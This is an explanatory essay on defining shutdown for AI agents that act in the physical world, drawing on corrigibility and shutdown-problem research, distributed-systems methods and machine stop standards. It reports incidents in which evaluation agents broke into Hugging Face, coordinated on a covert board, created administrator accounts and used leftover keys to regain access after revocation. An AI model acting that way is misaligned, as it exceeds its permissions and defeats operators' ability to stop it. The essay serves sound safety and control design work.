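# What it means for an AI agent to shut down once it has acted on the physical world

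## The question and where it comes from

Shutting down a computer program normally means that it stops running. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and some agents take actions whose results outlast the program, such as ordering goods, starting other programs or moving machinery. For these agents, "shut down" has no single obvious meaning, so someone has to define it before anyone can judge whether an agent has complied with a shutdown order (the authorised signal to shut down). In 2015, AI safety researchers pointed out that this definition was missing, and most formal work since then has avoided supplying one.

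An invented building site, run by an invented AI agent, illustrates the difficulty. Thirteen copies of the agent are running in two data centres. When the shutdown order arrives, a crane under the agent's control is holding a 2-tonne panel 20 metres above the ground. A concrete slab is half poured and supported by temporary props. Pumps are keeping a pit dry. Several drums of solvent still need to be disposed of, and steel the agent ordered is due the next day.

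The person who gave the order may have meant that the agent should suspend its computation. All thirteen copies then save their state to disk, so that someone can resume them later, and stop. On a single computer, that would complete the shutdown. On the site, it leaves a panel hanging from a crane that no longer receives commands, and whether the panel stays up depends on the crane's brakes, which the order didn't cover. The steel still arrives, and the pumps either stop, so the pit begins to fill, or keep running unmonitored.

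The order may instead have meant that the machines should stop. Every actuator (a motor, valve, brake or other device that turns a command into motion or force) then comes to rest. The panel is still in the air, and the pit floods because the pumps have stopped too. The thirteen copies can keep computing, and even placing orders, because stopping the machines does not require any software to end.

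The order may also have meant that the agent should undo what it has half built by lowering the panel, breaking out the slab, removing the props and canceling the steel. This would leave the least unfinished, but it would also keep the agent in charge of a crane for days after somebody told it to stop.

Which of these is right depends partly on why someone gave the order. A person who gave it because the agent had begun to behave oddly will not want the agent to keep dismantling a building until Thursday, but a person who is closing the site for the winter will not want it to stop with a panel still hanging from the hook.

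### The 2015 paper

Most theoretical work on shutdown describes an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the site agent's utility function counts finished floors, the agent has a default incentive to keep people from switching it off, since it can't finish floors while it is off.

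In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) use "corrigible" to describe the kind of agent they would prefer, one that tolerates or assists outside correction. They list four requirements. The agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it rewrites itself or creates new subsystems. The last requirement matters a good deal on a building site, where the agent may well have written the software that drives the crane.

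Corrigibility as a whole was too loose to analyse, so Soares and colleagues studied a small part of it, an agent with a shutdown button that is supposed to make it stop operating. They say they did not expect to put such buttons on real agents, and they used the button as a toy model small enough to reason about exactly. In the model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. The normal utility function (U_N) scores outcomes when nobody has pressed the button, and the shutdown utility function (U_S) scores them when somebody has. The paper's theorems concern how to combine the two functions so that the agent neither prevents the press nor provokes it.

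Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have U_S. In the simplest version of the model, the programmers have sorted the agent's possible final actions into those that count as a shutdown and those that don't, and U_S gives the shutdown actions a higher score. The difficulties with the panel, the pit and the slab all lie in that sorting, which the model takes as given. "This assumption is unrealistic," they write in a footnote, adding that defining safe shutdown behaviour adequately is a hard problem in its own right.

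The assumption becomes harder to maintain once they let the agent create subagents, which are programs or agents to which it hands work. The original hardware could then shut down on command while a subagent that ignores the button keeps running. A score based only on the agent's last action would miss this, so U_S also has to take account of its earlier actions. In their example, the agent writes new software that controls all the heavy machinery on a construction project, and they want that machinery to respond to the button by "safely coming to a halt". Here they worry about whether the agent would bother to write the software that way, and they do not say what a safe halt is for a crane with a load on it.

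They return to it near the end, in about six sentences. They write that if the agent runs on a single computer and has not yet had much to do with the outside world, we can picture it suspending itself to disk and turning off the power. They then ask what it should do if it has started constructing a building. Should it stop controlling its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby? Should it take down everything it has started, which would require some parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days?

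Soares and colleagues also warn that any shutdown policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials seems open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an outcome that meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. Real optimisation processes already produce similar surprises. In a 2002 experiment cited earlier in the paper, two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One resulting design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Similarly, if "shut down" includes "leave no drums of solvent awaiting disposal", the site agent could satisfy the instruction by emptying the drums into the pit.

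The passage answers none of these questions. It also compares only the two extremes of dropping control of everything now and taking everything apart. Most of what a sensible site manager would do lies between them. The manager would probably have the panel lowered and the crane parked, leave the slab on its props, and find somebody to mind the pumps. The paper doesn't rule out a shutdown like this, but it doesn't help anyone specify one.

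### Obeying the order and defining it

Whether an agent will obey a shutdown order is a separate question from what shutting down consists of, and an agent can do well on either while failing the other. If the site agent is perfectly obedient but shutdown is defined as "suspend all copies", it will comply at once and leave a panel hanging overhead. It may also ignore the order even when it has an excellent definition that provides for the crane, the pumps and the solvent.

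Most work on AI shutdown has focused on whether agents obey a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request into an agent's task and records whether the agent halts or continues. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems about how hard this combination is to achieve.

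In his model, pressing the button leads to a terminal state in which the agent "shuts down immediately", so the tree of possible choices ends there. He writes an agent's history as a list of scores, one for each time step. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ describes an agent that achieves 6 units of its goal at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down because someone has pressed the button. This is enough detail for the theorems, because they concern the agent's incentives before anyone presses the button. The last entry can stand for any ending in which the agent makes no further choices.

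It is less clear where the site agent's next ten minutes belong in such a list. Suppose the agent spends them lowering the panel. If those minutes come before the entry "shutdown", the agent has not shut down immediately. If they come after it, the state was not terminal, because the agent is still choosing actions while it lowers the panel. Anyone who wants to apply the proofs to a crane therefore has to decide first which event on the site "shutdown" refers to, though this is not a flaw in the proofs.

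In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) loosens Thornley's conditions. He replaces the button with a shutdown request, which can take any form. He drops the ban on causing such requests, because it might be good for an agent to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe. He requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, which he calls C, because "different shutdown behaviors may be desirable in different circumstances".

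That remark comes close to the question of definition, but C specifies only when the agent should shut down, not what it should then do. Thorstad narrows C to cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), because he is responding to the argument that such agents would be hard to stop. In his diagrams the agent ends up either on or off. He does report one result that bears on both questions. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the models' apparent resistance disappeared, so some of what looks like disobedience may be confusion about what the order requires.

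One paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), defends treating shutdown as a given. Its model represents shutdown as a variable with two values, 1 for shut down and 0 for not. The paper argues that this is reasonable because "shut down when told" is a relatively clear instruction, certainly clearer than "be helpful" or "do no harm". For example, when an aircraft's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot takes over, and where no human operator is available, engineers know how to bring a system into a fail-safe state. On this view, the only remaining task is to make sure the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition.

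This seems right for the autopilot, but the instruction is clear there because somebody decided long before take-off who takes the controls and what that person needs to know. On the building site, the agent is itself most of the surrounding infrastructure, and nobody is sitting in the crane. To make the site ready for a two-valued shutdown, someone would have to list what the agent hands over, to whom and how quickly. That list would contain most of the definition that the two-valued variable leaves out.

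The gap is harder to ignore if the agent's goal is to shut down. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an advanced AI system the primary goal of being shut down, so that a system capable enough to be dangerous would use its abilities to turn itself off. The system should not do this by blowing up the world, create many other powerful AI systems first to make sure that the shutdown has worked, or delay the shutdown while it rearranges the world in its favour. Conitzer therefore asks for a shutdown that is graceful and quick and has little influence on the world, though he concedes that this is, as usual, difficult to state precisely to an AI. On the site, a graceful shutdown conflicts with a quick one, because lowering the panel gently takes time and the quickest stop leaves it where it is.

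Another exception is *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), which points out that work an agent has delegated can continue after the agent stops, and that shutdown may not undo effects the agent has already had elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to make it "come to a halt in a safe state", but does not define "safe state". The term generally means a condition in which the risk of harm is acceptably low without further action by the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that provisions of this kind rarely give enough detail to settle what counts as a safe state. It surveys forty instruments of AI governance and finds binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

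### What a definition has to settle

One could try to keep the word thin. "Shut down" would mean "suspend every copy" and nothing more, and the operator would deal with the rest through separate orders beforehand: lower the panel, hand the pumps to the site crew, cancel the steel. For a planned closure this is probably the best arrangement. It depends on someone who knows everything the agent is in the middle of, and on enough trust in the agent to let it work through the list. A person who gives the order in alarm may have neither, so the decisions have to exist before the order does. For the site they are these:

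1. What has to stop. Thirteen copies are running, and they may have started other programs or passed work to other agents.
2. How each machine comes to rest, given that a sudden loss of power does one thing to an idle mixer and another to a loaded crane.
3. Which activities continue after the order, for how long, and under whose control. The pumps are the plainest case.
4. What becomes of the slab, the solvent and the steel, each of which someone could finish, make safe, undo or simply leave.
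5. Who chooses among these options: the designer in advance, the person who gives the order, or the agent itself.
6. How the chosen definition enters the agent's objective without rewarding the agent for pouring solvent into a pit.
7. What "no further effect" is relative to. If the agent suspends itself and the pit floods overnight, whether the flood counts as the agent's effect depends on the course of events one compares it with.
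8. How anyone checks that the shutdown is complete, preferably without having to take the agent's word for it.

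## Deciding what has to stop when the agent runs on many machines

Suspending the thirteen copies of the site agent is easier than deciding what else has to stop. Last week the agent started a purchasing subagent, which runs on another company's servers. In March it set up a scheduled job that orders concrete at six every morning. It also wrote the software that turns an instruction such as "lift panel 7" into crane movements. A supplier is loading a lorry with steel that the agent ordered, and a formwork crew (the carpenters who build the moulds for the concrete) reads the agent's messages each morning to find out where to work. Whoever gives the shutdown order needs to know which of these it covers.

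### Three ways to draw the boundary

One way to decide what has to stop is to count as part of the agent everything it started, and everything those things started in turn. Another is to count everything that still takes instructions from it. A third is to count everything that uses its credentials, meaning the passwords, keys, access tokens and payment accounts that make other systems accept its requests.

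These tests give different answers for most of the site. Suppose the operator launched all thirteen copies, and one of them, the lead copy, assigns the day's work to the other twelve.

| | Did the lead copy start it? | Does the lead copy still direct it? | Does it act on the agent's credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other twelve copies | No, the operator did | Yes | Yes |
| Purchasing subagent | Yes | No, it works from last week's brief | No, it has its own account |
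| Six o'clock concrete job | Yes | No, it runs unattended | Yes |
| Crane control software | In part: the agent wrote it, and a technician installed it | Yes | No, it runs under the crane's own account |
| Steel supplier | Only the order | No, it works from the contract | Only if it charges the agent's account |
| Formwork crew | No, the building company hired them | Yes | No |

Soares and colleagues come closest to using origin as the test, since they want shutdown to reach the subagents that an agent builds. They add that the agent shouldn't pursue this "at all costs", because it might then spend a great deal of effort repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. On the site, the origin test covers the purchasing subagent, which the other two tests miss, but it doesn't cover anything the agent recruited but didn't build.

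In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched these agents separately and meant to keep them apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages on a shared board and about 700 took part in the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agent histories at random and found that 9 included work that traced back to that one agent. OpenAI had launched all of these agents, so a record of which agent launched which would show none under that agent.

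Direction handles this case better, but it is hard to observe from outside, and it leaves out anything that no longer needs instructions. The concrete job, for example, will keep placing orders at six every morning without further instructions. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives a similar example from payments. Stopping an agent may not cancel a payment it has already instructed another system to make, so the business has to find out whether the money has gone.

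Credentials are the easiest of the three to act on, because a system that accepts a key can also refuse it. But it is also easy to revoke too much or too little access, and OpenAI's technical report on the July incident contains an example of each. Many of the company's research workloads shared one credential for an internal server that supplied software packages, so revoking it would have disrupted workloads that weren't involved. The agents had also created their own administrator accounts, 22 of which staff later removed, and a list of the credentials OpenAI had issued would not have included those.

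Since each test misses something, it seems safest to list whatever meets any one of them and then decide about each entry separately. The operator need not switch off everything on the list. The crane software should stop accepting lift instructions from the agent, but what the crane then does with its load is a different decision. The operator cannot shut down a formwork crew, but can tell the crew and the steel supplier that the agent's instructions no longer count and who will give instructions from now on.

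All three tests leave out copies of the same model that other companies run for their own purposes. Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service does not automatically cover independently operated versions. This omission doesn't matter if the site is closing for the winter. But if the operator is stopping the agent because the model has begun to behave badly, every other agent built on that model is a concern, including agents that have never exchanged a message with this one. OpenAI took this approach in its July incident, stopping the model behind most of the intrusion and models derived from it.

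### Coordinated shutdown

A list of what has to stop doesn't settle how to stop it, and some of the things on it may react when others stop. Lu describes a procedure for this called "coordinated shutdown". It is meant for AI evaluations, where the things to be stopped are programs rather than cranes, but most of it also applies to the site.

Long before anyone orders a shutdown, the system that hosts the agent keeps a record of everything the agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions each one uses. The agent must not be able to alter the record or the shutdown controls. On the site, the record would have an entry from March for the concrete job and one from last week for the purchasing subagent. Without those entries, no one would discover the concrete job until six the next morning. Lu also notes that if the records are incomplete, the operator can't pick out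 only the affected work, so the shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

When ordered to shut down the agent, the operator first looks for anything that would start because the agent has stopped. Lu gives the example of a program that launches a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, and says that somebody must disable this task before stopping the agent. Such programs are common and usually have a legitimate purpose. Each of the site's two data centres might have a supervisor program that monitors the copies in the other and replaces any that stop responding. If the operator stops seven copies in one building but leaves the supervisors running, seven new ones may be running in the other a minute later.

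Some triggers that fire when the agent goes silent are protective, however. The pump controller might run the pumps at full speed if it loses contact with the agent, and the crane's brake might close when commands stop. An operator who disabled every such trigger would remove these protections too. Lu's procedure partly addresses this by having a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops if a service has to continue. On a site, the operator would also have to disable the triggers that start new work while leaving on those that keep something safe.

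The operator can now stop the agent and the work it started. This means cancelling running and pending tasks, disabling schedules, revoking access, and dealing with saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work later. If another program has already acted on those instructions, it may have to stop too. Other agents may also use what is left behind. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

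Lu doesn't say whether cancelling tasks should come before or after revoking access. Cancelling often requires access. The purchasing subagent, for example, has to log in to the supplier's system to withdraw an order, and it can't do that once the operator has revoked its account. But if the operator cancels first, a program that has started to misbehave can use the time before its access is revoked to launch something else or create a new account. For a planned closure, then, the operator should cancel first. If the program may be misbehaving, it is better to revoke access first, even though somebody will then have to call the supplier to withdraw the order.

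In an emergency there may also be no time to go through a list. According to Gulf News, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. Most current agents consist of a model on one set of servers and a program elsewhere that carries out the model's choices. If the link between them is cut, every copy of the agent stops receiving decisions at the same time, including copies missing from the list. The concrete job keeps running, however, because it doesn't use the model.

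Either way, an independent check follows. Lu says that when activity is unsafe, the stop should come before the check.

### How long it took in July 2026

OpenAI had no procedure like this for its evaluations, and the dates in its technical report give some idea of the consequences.

OpenAI had two early opportunities to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the package server, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. The rebuild happened to wipe the board on which the agents had been exchanging messages, but the leaders handling the incident had not understood what the board was for. The company restarted its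 cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

The intrusion into Hugging Face ended about a week before OpenAI began stopping the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how the company removed the attackers' footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later reconstruction, dates the last 1,130 of roughly 17,600 actions to 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues say they do not know why. So for several days the agents no longer had access to Hugging Face but were still operating inside OpenAI.

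OpenAI's own shutdown began with another alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account on the package server. Staff began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI records that responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours later. An account keeps working after the program that created it stops, so anything else with the password could have continued to use it.

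In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six groups of containers (isolated environments in which programs run) that the models had created, and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had been using for messages. That day OpenAI also blocked the evaluation from launching. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the family of models behind most of the intrusion, and the company had locked away the models' weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was receiving little traffic.

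How long the shutdown took therefore depends on what counts as the agents. After the alert, it took about a day to block new runs of the evaluation, four days to shut down the known workloads, and ten days to find the last version of the model. That version was found after the count on 23 July, so the count was incomplete.

The agents had trouble stopping each other as well. Some had left a control script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a message in which one agent complains that another agent's programs on those servers were blocking its queue and were still running despite its requests to pause. Software of this kind can keep running on somebody else's machine after the agent that wrote it has stopped, and that agent's operator may have no way to reach it.

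Anthropic disclosed an incident on 30 July 2026 that raises the same difficulty. Lu cites it alongside OpenAI's as a recent incident during evaluation. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the company's models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Ending the test stops the model from producing more packages, but the owners of other computers still have to find and remove any copies already on them.

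OpenAI has since tightened its rules. When its monitoring of the models' reasoning raises one of the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The alert of 19 July came from a different tool, so the rule might not have applied to it, but five and a half hours is eleven times that limit. The company is also building tools to halt evaluations across the organisation by type of workload, type of agent or task. These would help staff find what to stop, if someone has labelled the workloads correctly.

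### Tracing the work

Computer scientists were studying how to tell whether work spread across many machines has finished long before there were AI agents. Checking whether each program is busy, one at a time, can miss unfinished work even if every program reports its status correctly. Suppose the purchasing subagent is about to send a booking program a request to find a lorry. The operator checks the booking program, which is idle because the request hasn't arrived. The subagent then sends the request and goes idle. The operator checks the subagent next, finds it idle too, and concludes that all work has ended. But the request is still travelling across the network and will start more work when it arrives.

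Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a solution in 1980, in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*. They consider work that spreads out from one starting program. Every other program is idle until a message gives it work. While it is working it can send work to others, and when it has finished it goes idle until another message arrives. Their method, in its usual form, adds the following rules:

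1. The recipient of a message must eventually send back an acknowledgement.
2. Each program counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet.
3. An idle program that receives work remembers who sent it and holds back the acknowledgement. While it is involved in the computation, it acknowledges any further messages at once.
4. When it is idle again and its own count is zero, it sends the acknowledgement it has been holding back, and is no longer involved.

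When the starting program is idle and its count is zero, all the work has ended. In the example, the lead copy asks the subagent to arrange the steel, and the subagent asks the booking program for a lorry. Each sender then has a count of 1. The subagent may have nothing left to do, but it can't acknowledge the lead copy's request until the booking program acknowledges its own. Once the booking program has found a lorry, it sends that acknowledgement, and the subagent's count drops to zero. The subagent then acknowledges the lead copy's request, and the lead copy's count drops to zero too. The lead copy's count can't reach zero while a request is still on its way, because a sender counts each message from the moment it leaves.

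The method only detects that work has ended, so an operator would first have to cancel tasks or forbid new ones, then wait for the counts to fall. If a program crashes while holding back an acknowledgement, the lead copy waits forever. That is inconvenient but safer than a false report that everything has stopped.

Two other failures are worse. A program may acknowledge work that it hasn't finished, and work may pass through a channel that the count doesn't cover. In July, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on their board, a package server that OpenAI had never intended for messages. On the site, the emails to the supplier and the morning messages to the formwork crew would escape the count in the same way, unless people agree to acknowledge them. Tracing therefore suits an orderly shutdown, in which the programs cooperate and the operator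 wants to be sure that the last lorry has been either booked or cancelled.

### Letting authority lapse

The alternative is to give the agent authority that expires by itself. *Leases*, a 1989 paper by Cary Gray and David Cheriton, proposed this kind of authority for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server grants each computer a lease, which lets it rely on its copy for a fixed period. Before anyone changes a file, the server must either get approval from every computer that holds a lease on it or wait for the leases to expire. A computer that has crashed or lost its connection can therefore delay a change by at most one lease period, and the server doesn't have to determine what happened to it.

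For the site agent, a lease could cover the authority to move the crane or to place an order. The lease might last 60 seconds, with a separate server renewing it every 20 seconds. To shut the agent down, the operator tells the server to stop renewing. Nobody has to find or contact the thirteen copies, or any other copy the operator doesn't know about. The crane controller and the ordering system must refuse commands once the lease has expired, because if the agent itself did the checking, the operator would have to trust it to stop.

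The stop isn't immediate, but one can calculate how late it might be. Suppose the server renews the lease at 12:00:00 and the shutdown order comes an instant later. By the server's clock, the lease expires at 12:01:00. If the crane controller's clock is 1 second slow, the controller will go on accepting commands until 12:01:01. A crane movement that starts at that moment and lasts 20 seconds ends at 12:01:21. So the last new movement can begin 61 seconds after the order, and the crane can still be moving 81 seconds after it. Writing *L* for the time left on the lease, *e* for the clock error and *d* for the duration of the longest command, the latest possible action ends at

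*L* + *e* + *d* = 60 + 1 + 20 = 81 seconds.

This is the worst case, but if the order comes just before a renewal, only 40 seconds remain on the lease and the limit is 61 seconds. The controller could also refuse any movement that would outlast the lease, which removes *d* from the sum and lowers the worst case to 61 seconds.

The sum depends on details that are easy to overlook. If the controller accepts a list of five 20-second movements and checks the lease only once, before the first, the crane may keep moving for 161 seconds. If a copy can pass its authority to a subagent for a new 60 seconds, and the subagent can do the same, the sum has no limit. Any authority the agent passes on therefore has to expire when the agent's own does.

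The incident reports show two ways that relying on expiry can fail. According to OpenAI, the credentials that agents obtained on 9 July included access tokens valid for a year. A lease that long is little use when a crane has to stop soon. Later the agents stole a key that let them issue administrator credentials for themselves. Authority doesn't lapse if the agent can renew it on its own, so the server that grants the leases has to be out of the agent's reach.

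Leases can also stop work that nobody wanted to stop. If the network between the site and the lease server fails for more than a minute, the agent loses control of the crane. A shorter lease makes shutdown quicker but causes more of these interruptions. Stopping a loaded crane is no gentler when the cause is a network fault than when it is an order, so choosing 60 seconds means assuming that the crane can cope with losing its instructions at any time. Ending the lease also won't turn back the steel, because the supplier is acting on an order that was valid when the agent sent it.

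On balance, leases seem the better basis for a shutdown that may have to happen in an emergency, because they don't depend on a complete record or on the agent's cooperation. The operator can still send cancellations to everything on the record, and anything they don't reach can run only until its lease expires.

### Saving thirteen copies so that they agree

If nobody intends to restart the agent, stopping everything is enough. Suspending it is harder, because the operator also needs thirteen saved states that are consistent with one another.

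Suppose copy 4 plans the lifts and copy 9 runs the crane. Copy 4 saves its state at 12:00:00 but hasn't quite stopped, and at 12:00:02 it gives copy 9 the job of lifting panel 7. Copy 9 accepts and saves its state at 12:00:05. When somebody resumes the agent, copy 4's record shows the job as unassigned, while copy 9's record shows that copy 9 has it. Copy 4 may now give the job to copy 10, and two copies will try to lift the same panel. The job can also be lost. If copy 9 saves before the job arrives and copy 4 saves after sending it, copy 4's record shows the job as handed over, but the job is missing from copy 9's record, so the panel stays on the ground. With purchases, the same two errors would mean that the steel is ordered twice or not at all.

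Even if perfect clocks let every copy save its state at the same moment, a message still travelling over the network would be missing from all the saved states. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport describe a method that needs no common clock. It assumes that no message is lost and that each connection delivers messages in the order they were sent. One copy begins by saving its own state. Before sending anything else, it sends every other copy a special message called a marker. When each of the other copies first receives a marker, it immediately saves its state and then sends markers to all the others. After saving its state, each copy records the ordinary messages that arrive over each connection until a marker arrives over that connection. The snapshot consists of the thirteen saved states and the recorded messages.

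In the first example, copy 4 saves its state, sends its markers, and only then sends the job. Since messages arrive in order, copy 9 receives the marker before the job and saves its state without it. Both records show the job as not yet given out. In the second example, copy 9 has already saved its state because of a marker from another copy. The job from copy 4 then arrives before copy 4's own marker, so copy 9 records it as a message in transit. Whoever resumes the agent delivers that message to copy 9, which then has the job.

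A snapshot of thirteen copies takes only 156 markers, since each copy sends one to each of the other twelve. The snapshot may record a combination of states that never existed at any single instant. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could still have passed through that combination between the start and end of the snapshot, so the copies can safely continue from it.

Their method lets the copies keep working during the snapshot. To suspend the agent, each copy would stop choosing actions as soon as it had saved its state, but it would have to keep running to record late messages until the last marker arrived. If the operator has cut the network because of an alarm, some markers will never arrive, and the copies will have to save what they have without knowing whether their records agree. A hasty stop may therefore leave an agent that nobody can safely resume, though in an alarm that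 risk is probably worth taking.

Even a perfect snapshot contains only the copies and their messages. The crane, the pit and the slab keep changing while the agent is off. If somebody resumes the agent after three weeks, its records will show wet concrete, a dry pit, a panel hanging 20 metres up, and steel due to arrive tomorrow. By then the concrete has set, someone has lowered the panel by hand and sent the crane to another site, and the steel has been rusting by the gate for twenty days.

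The messages in transit make the snapshot consistent, but replaying them is dangerous when they are commands to machinery. One may be an instruction to lower the hook by 12 metres, which was sensible when copy 4 sent it. Delivering it three weeks later would lower the hook and anything now on it, possibly onto someone standing below. Messages should be replayed if the copies only exchange data, but the operator should discard commands to machinery and let the agent decide again once it has up-to-date information.

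Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state before an evaluation restarts. A building site needs at least those checks and a fresh survey. Every lease in the saved state will have expired by the time anyone resumes the agent, so it will be able to read its cameras but not move the crane. The operator can withhold new leases until somebody has walked round the site and compared it with the agent's records.

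## Stopping machinery without causing harm

When the site agent's lease expires, or an operator revokes its access, the crane controller stops accepting lift instructions. Depending on its design, the crane may then cut the power to its motors immediately, slow down and then cut the power, or slow down and hold still with the power on. Machine builders had standard names for these three kinds of stop long before AI agents operated cranes.

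### Three kinds of stop

The names come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which divides stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators immediately. After that, nothing controls the motion except brakes that work without power.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 uses power to bring the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

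Cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) doesn't always stop a machine soonest. A large saw blade can coast for a long time after its motor loses power, whereas a powered motor might have braked it in a few seconds. The advantage of a category 0 stop is that it doesn't depend on the software that controls the motion.

The current edition of the standard dates from 2016 and has a 2021 amendment. The 2016 edition revised the requirements for emergency stops and for "safe torque off", a function that prevents a motor from producing any turning force (IEC, 2016). A hoist motor in that state can't hold up its load, so a brake must. In Europe, CENELEC's *EN 60204-1:2018+A1:2025* (2025) adds the amendment, and countries have until April 2028 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

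An ordinary stop can belong to any of the three categories, but an emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. If somebody's sleeve is caught in a machine and the power stays on, a fault could start the machine moving again. The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks of the particular machine.

An emergency stop also differs from an ordinary shutdown in being a response to danger. A person triggers it with a single action, and it overrides whatever the machine is doing, even if that spoils the work or damages the machine. In an ordinary shutdown, the machine has time to finish its cycle, put down what it is holding and park. An emergency stop button stays in once pressed, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The new device standard from IEC (2026) covers only buttons and similar devices that latch mechanically in this way.

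Some machines are better without an emergency stop. ISO 13850, the general standard on emergency stops, exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce (ISO, 2015). The pumps that keep the site's pit dry may be an example, which is one reason not to connect every machine on the site to the same emergency stop button.

### The same order on three machines

The table shows what each category would do to the crane and two other machines the agent might control. One is a concrete pump, which pushes wet concrete through a pipe to the slab. The other is a two-legged robot that carries tools and stays upright only by balancing.

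| | Cut power immediately (category 0) | Brake, then cut power (category 1) | Brake, keep power on (category 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane with a panel | Brakes close; a moving panel swings | Crane slows smoothly, then brakes close | Motors hold the panel and can still lower it |
| Concrete pump | Pumping stops; pressure may remain in the pipe | Pump can relieve the pressure before switching off | Pump waits, ready to relieve the pressure or resume |
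| Balancing robot | Robot falls | Robot crouches or sits, then switches off | Robot stands still, balancing |

Hoist brakes are normally closed by springs and held open by power, so a power cut closes them. If the crane was still when the order arrived, the panel hanging 20 metres up will therefore probably stay there. If the crane was moving, choosing how to stop it is harder. Suppose the trolley, the carriage that runs along the crane's arm, is carrying the panel at 1.5 metres per second on 10 metres of cable. If the trolley stops almost instantly, the panel swings about 1.5 metres past it, then about as far back the other way. If the trolley slows down steadily over 6.3 seconds, the time of one full swing, the panel ends up hanging almost still, but it travels about 4.8 metres first.

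The abrupt stop is better if someone is working on a scaffold 3 metres ahead of the panel, but the smooth one is better if the scaffold is a metre behind, because it keeps the panel from swinging back. The crane controller can't determine from the command "stop" alone where the scaffold is.

A crane that is safe for ten minutes may not be safe overnight. Clamping every joint is a sensible way to stop a tower crane briefly, but if it is left that way, a strong wind against the locked arm could topple it. Before leaving a crane unattended, operators normally take the load off the hook and free the arm to turn with the wind, like a weathervane.

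A concrete pump has a stirring shaft in its hopper, and if somebody's arm is caught there, the power has to go off immediately. If nobody is in danger, it is better to run the pump backwards for a few strokes before turning it off. This relieves pressure in the pipe, which could otherwise throw concrete at whoever opens it to clear a blockage. Either way, the concrete left in the pipe begins to set, so the pump still needs attention after it stops.

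A robot that has to balance needs power and working software even to stand still. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so the robot must either fall or get down first. Getting down takes a few seconds and may be impossible if the robot is halfway up a ladder. It also relies on the same sensors and balancing software whose malfunction may be the reason somebody pressed the stop button.

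No finished international standard covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. An ISO committee is still reviewing a draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, which covers both legged and wheeled robots of this kind that "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the original proposal to ISO, existing standards leave these robots out. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industrial settings.

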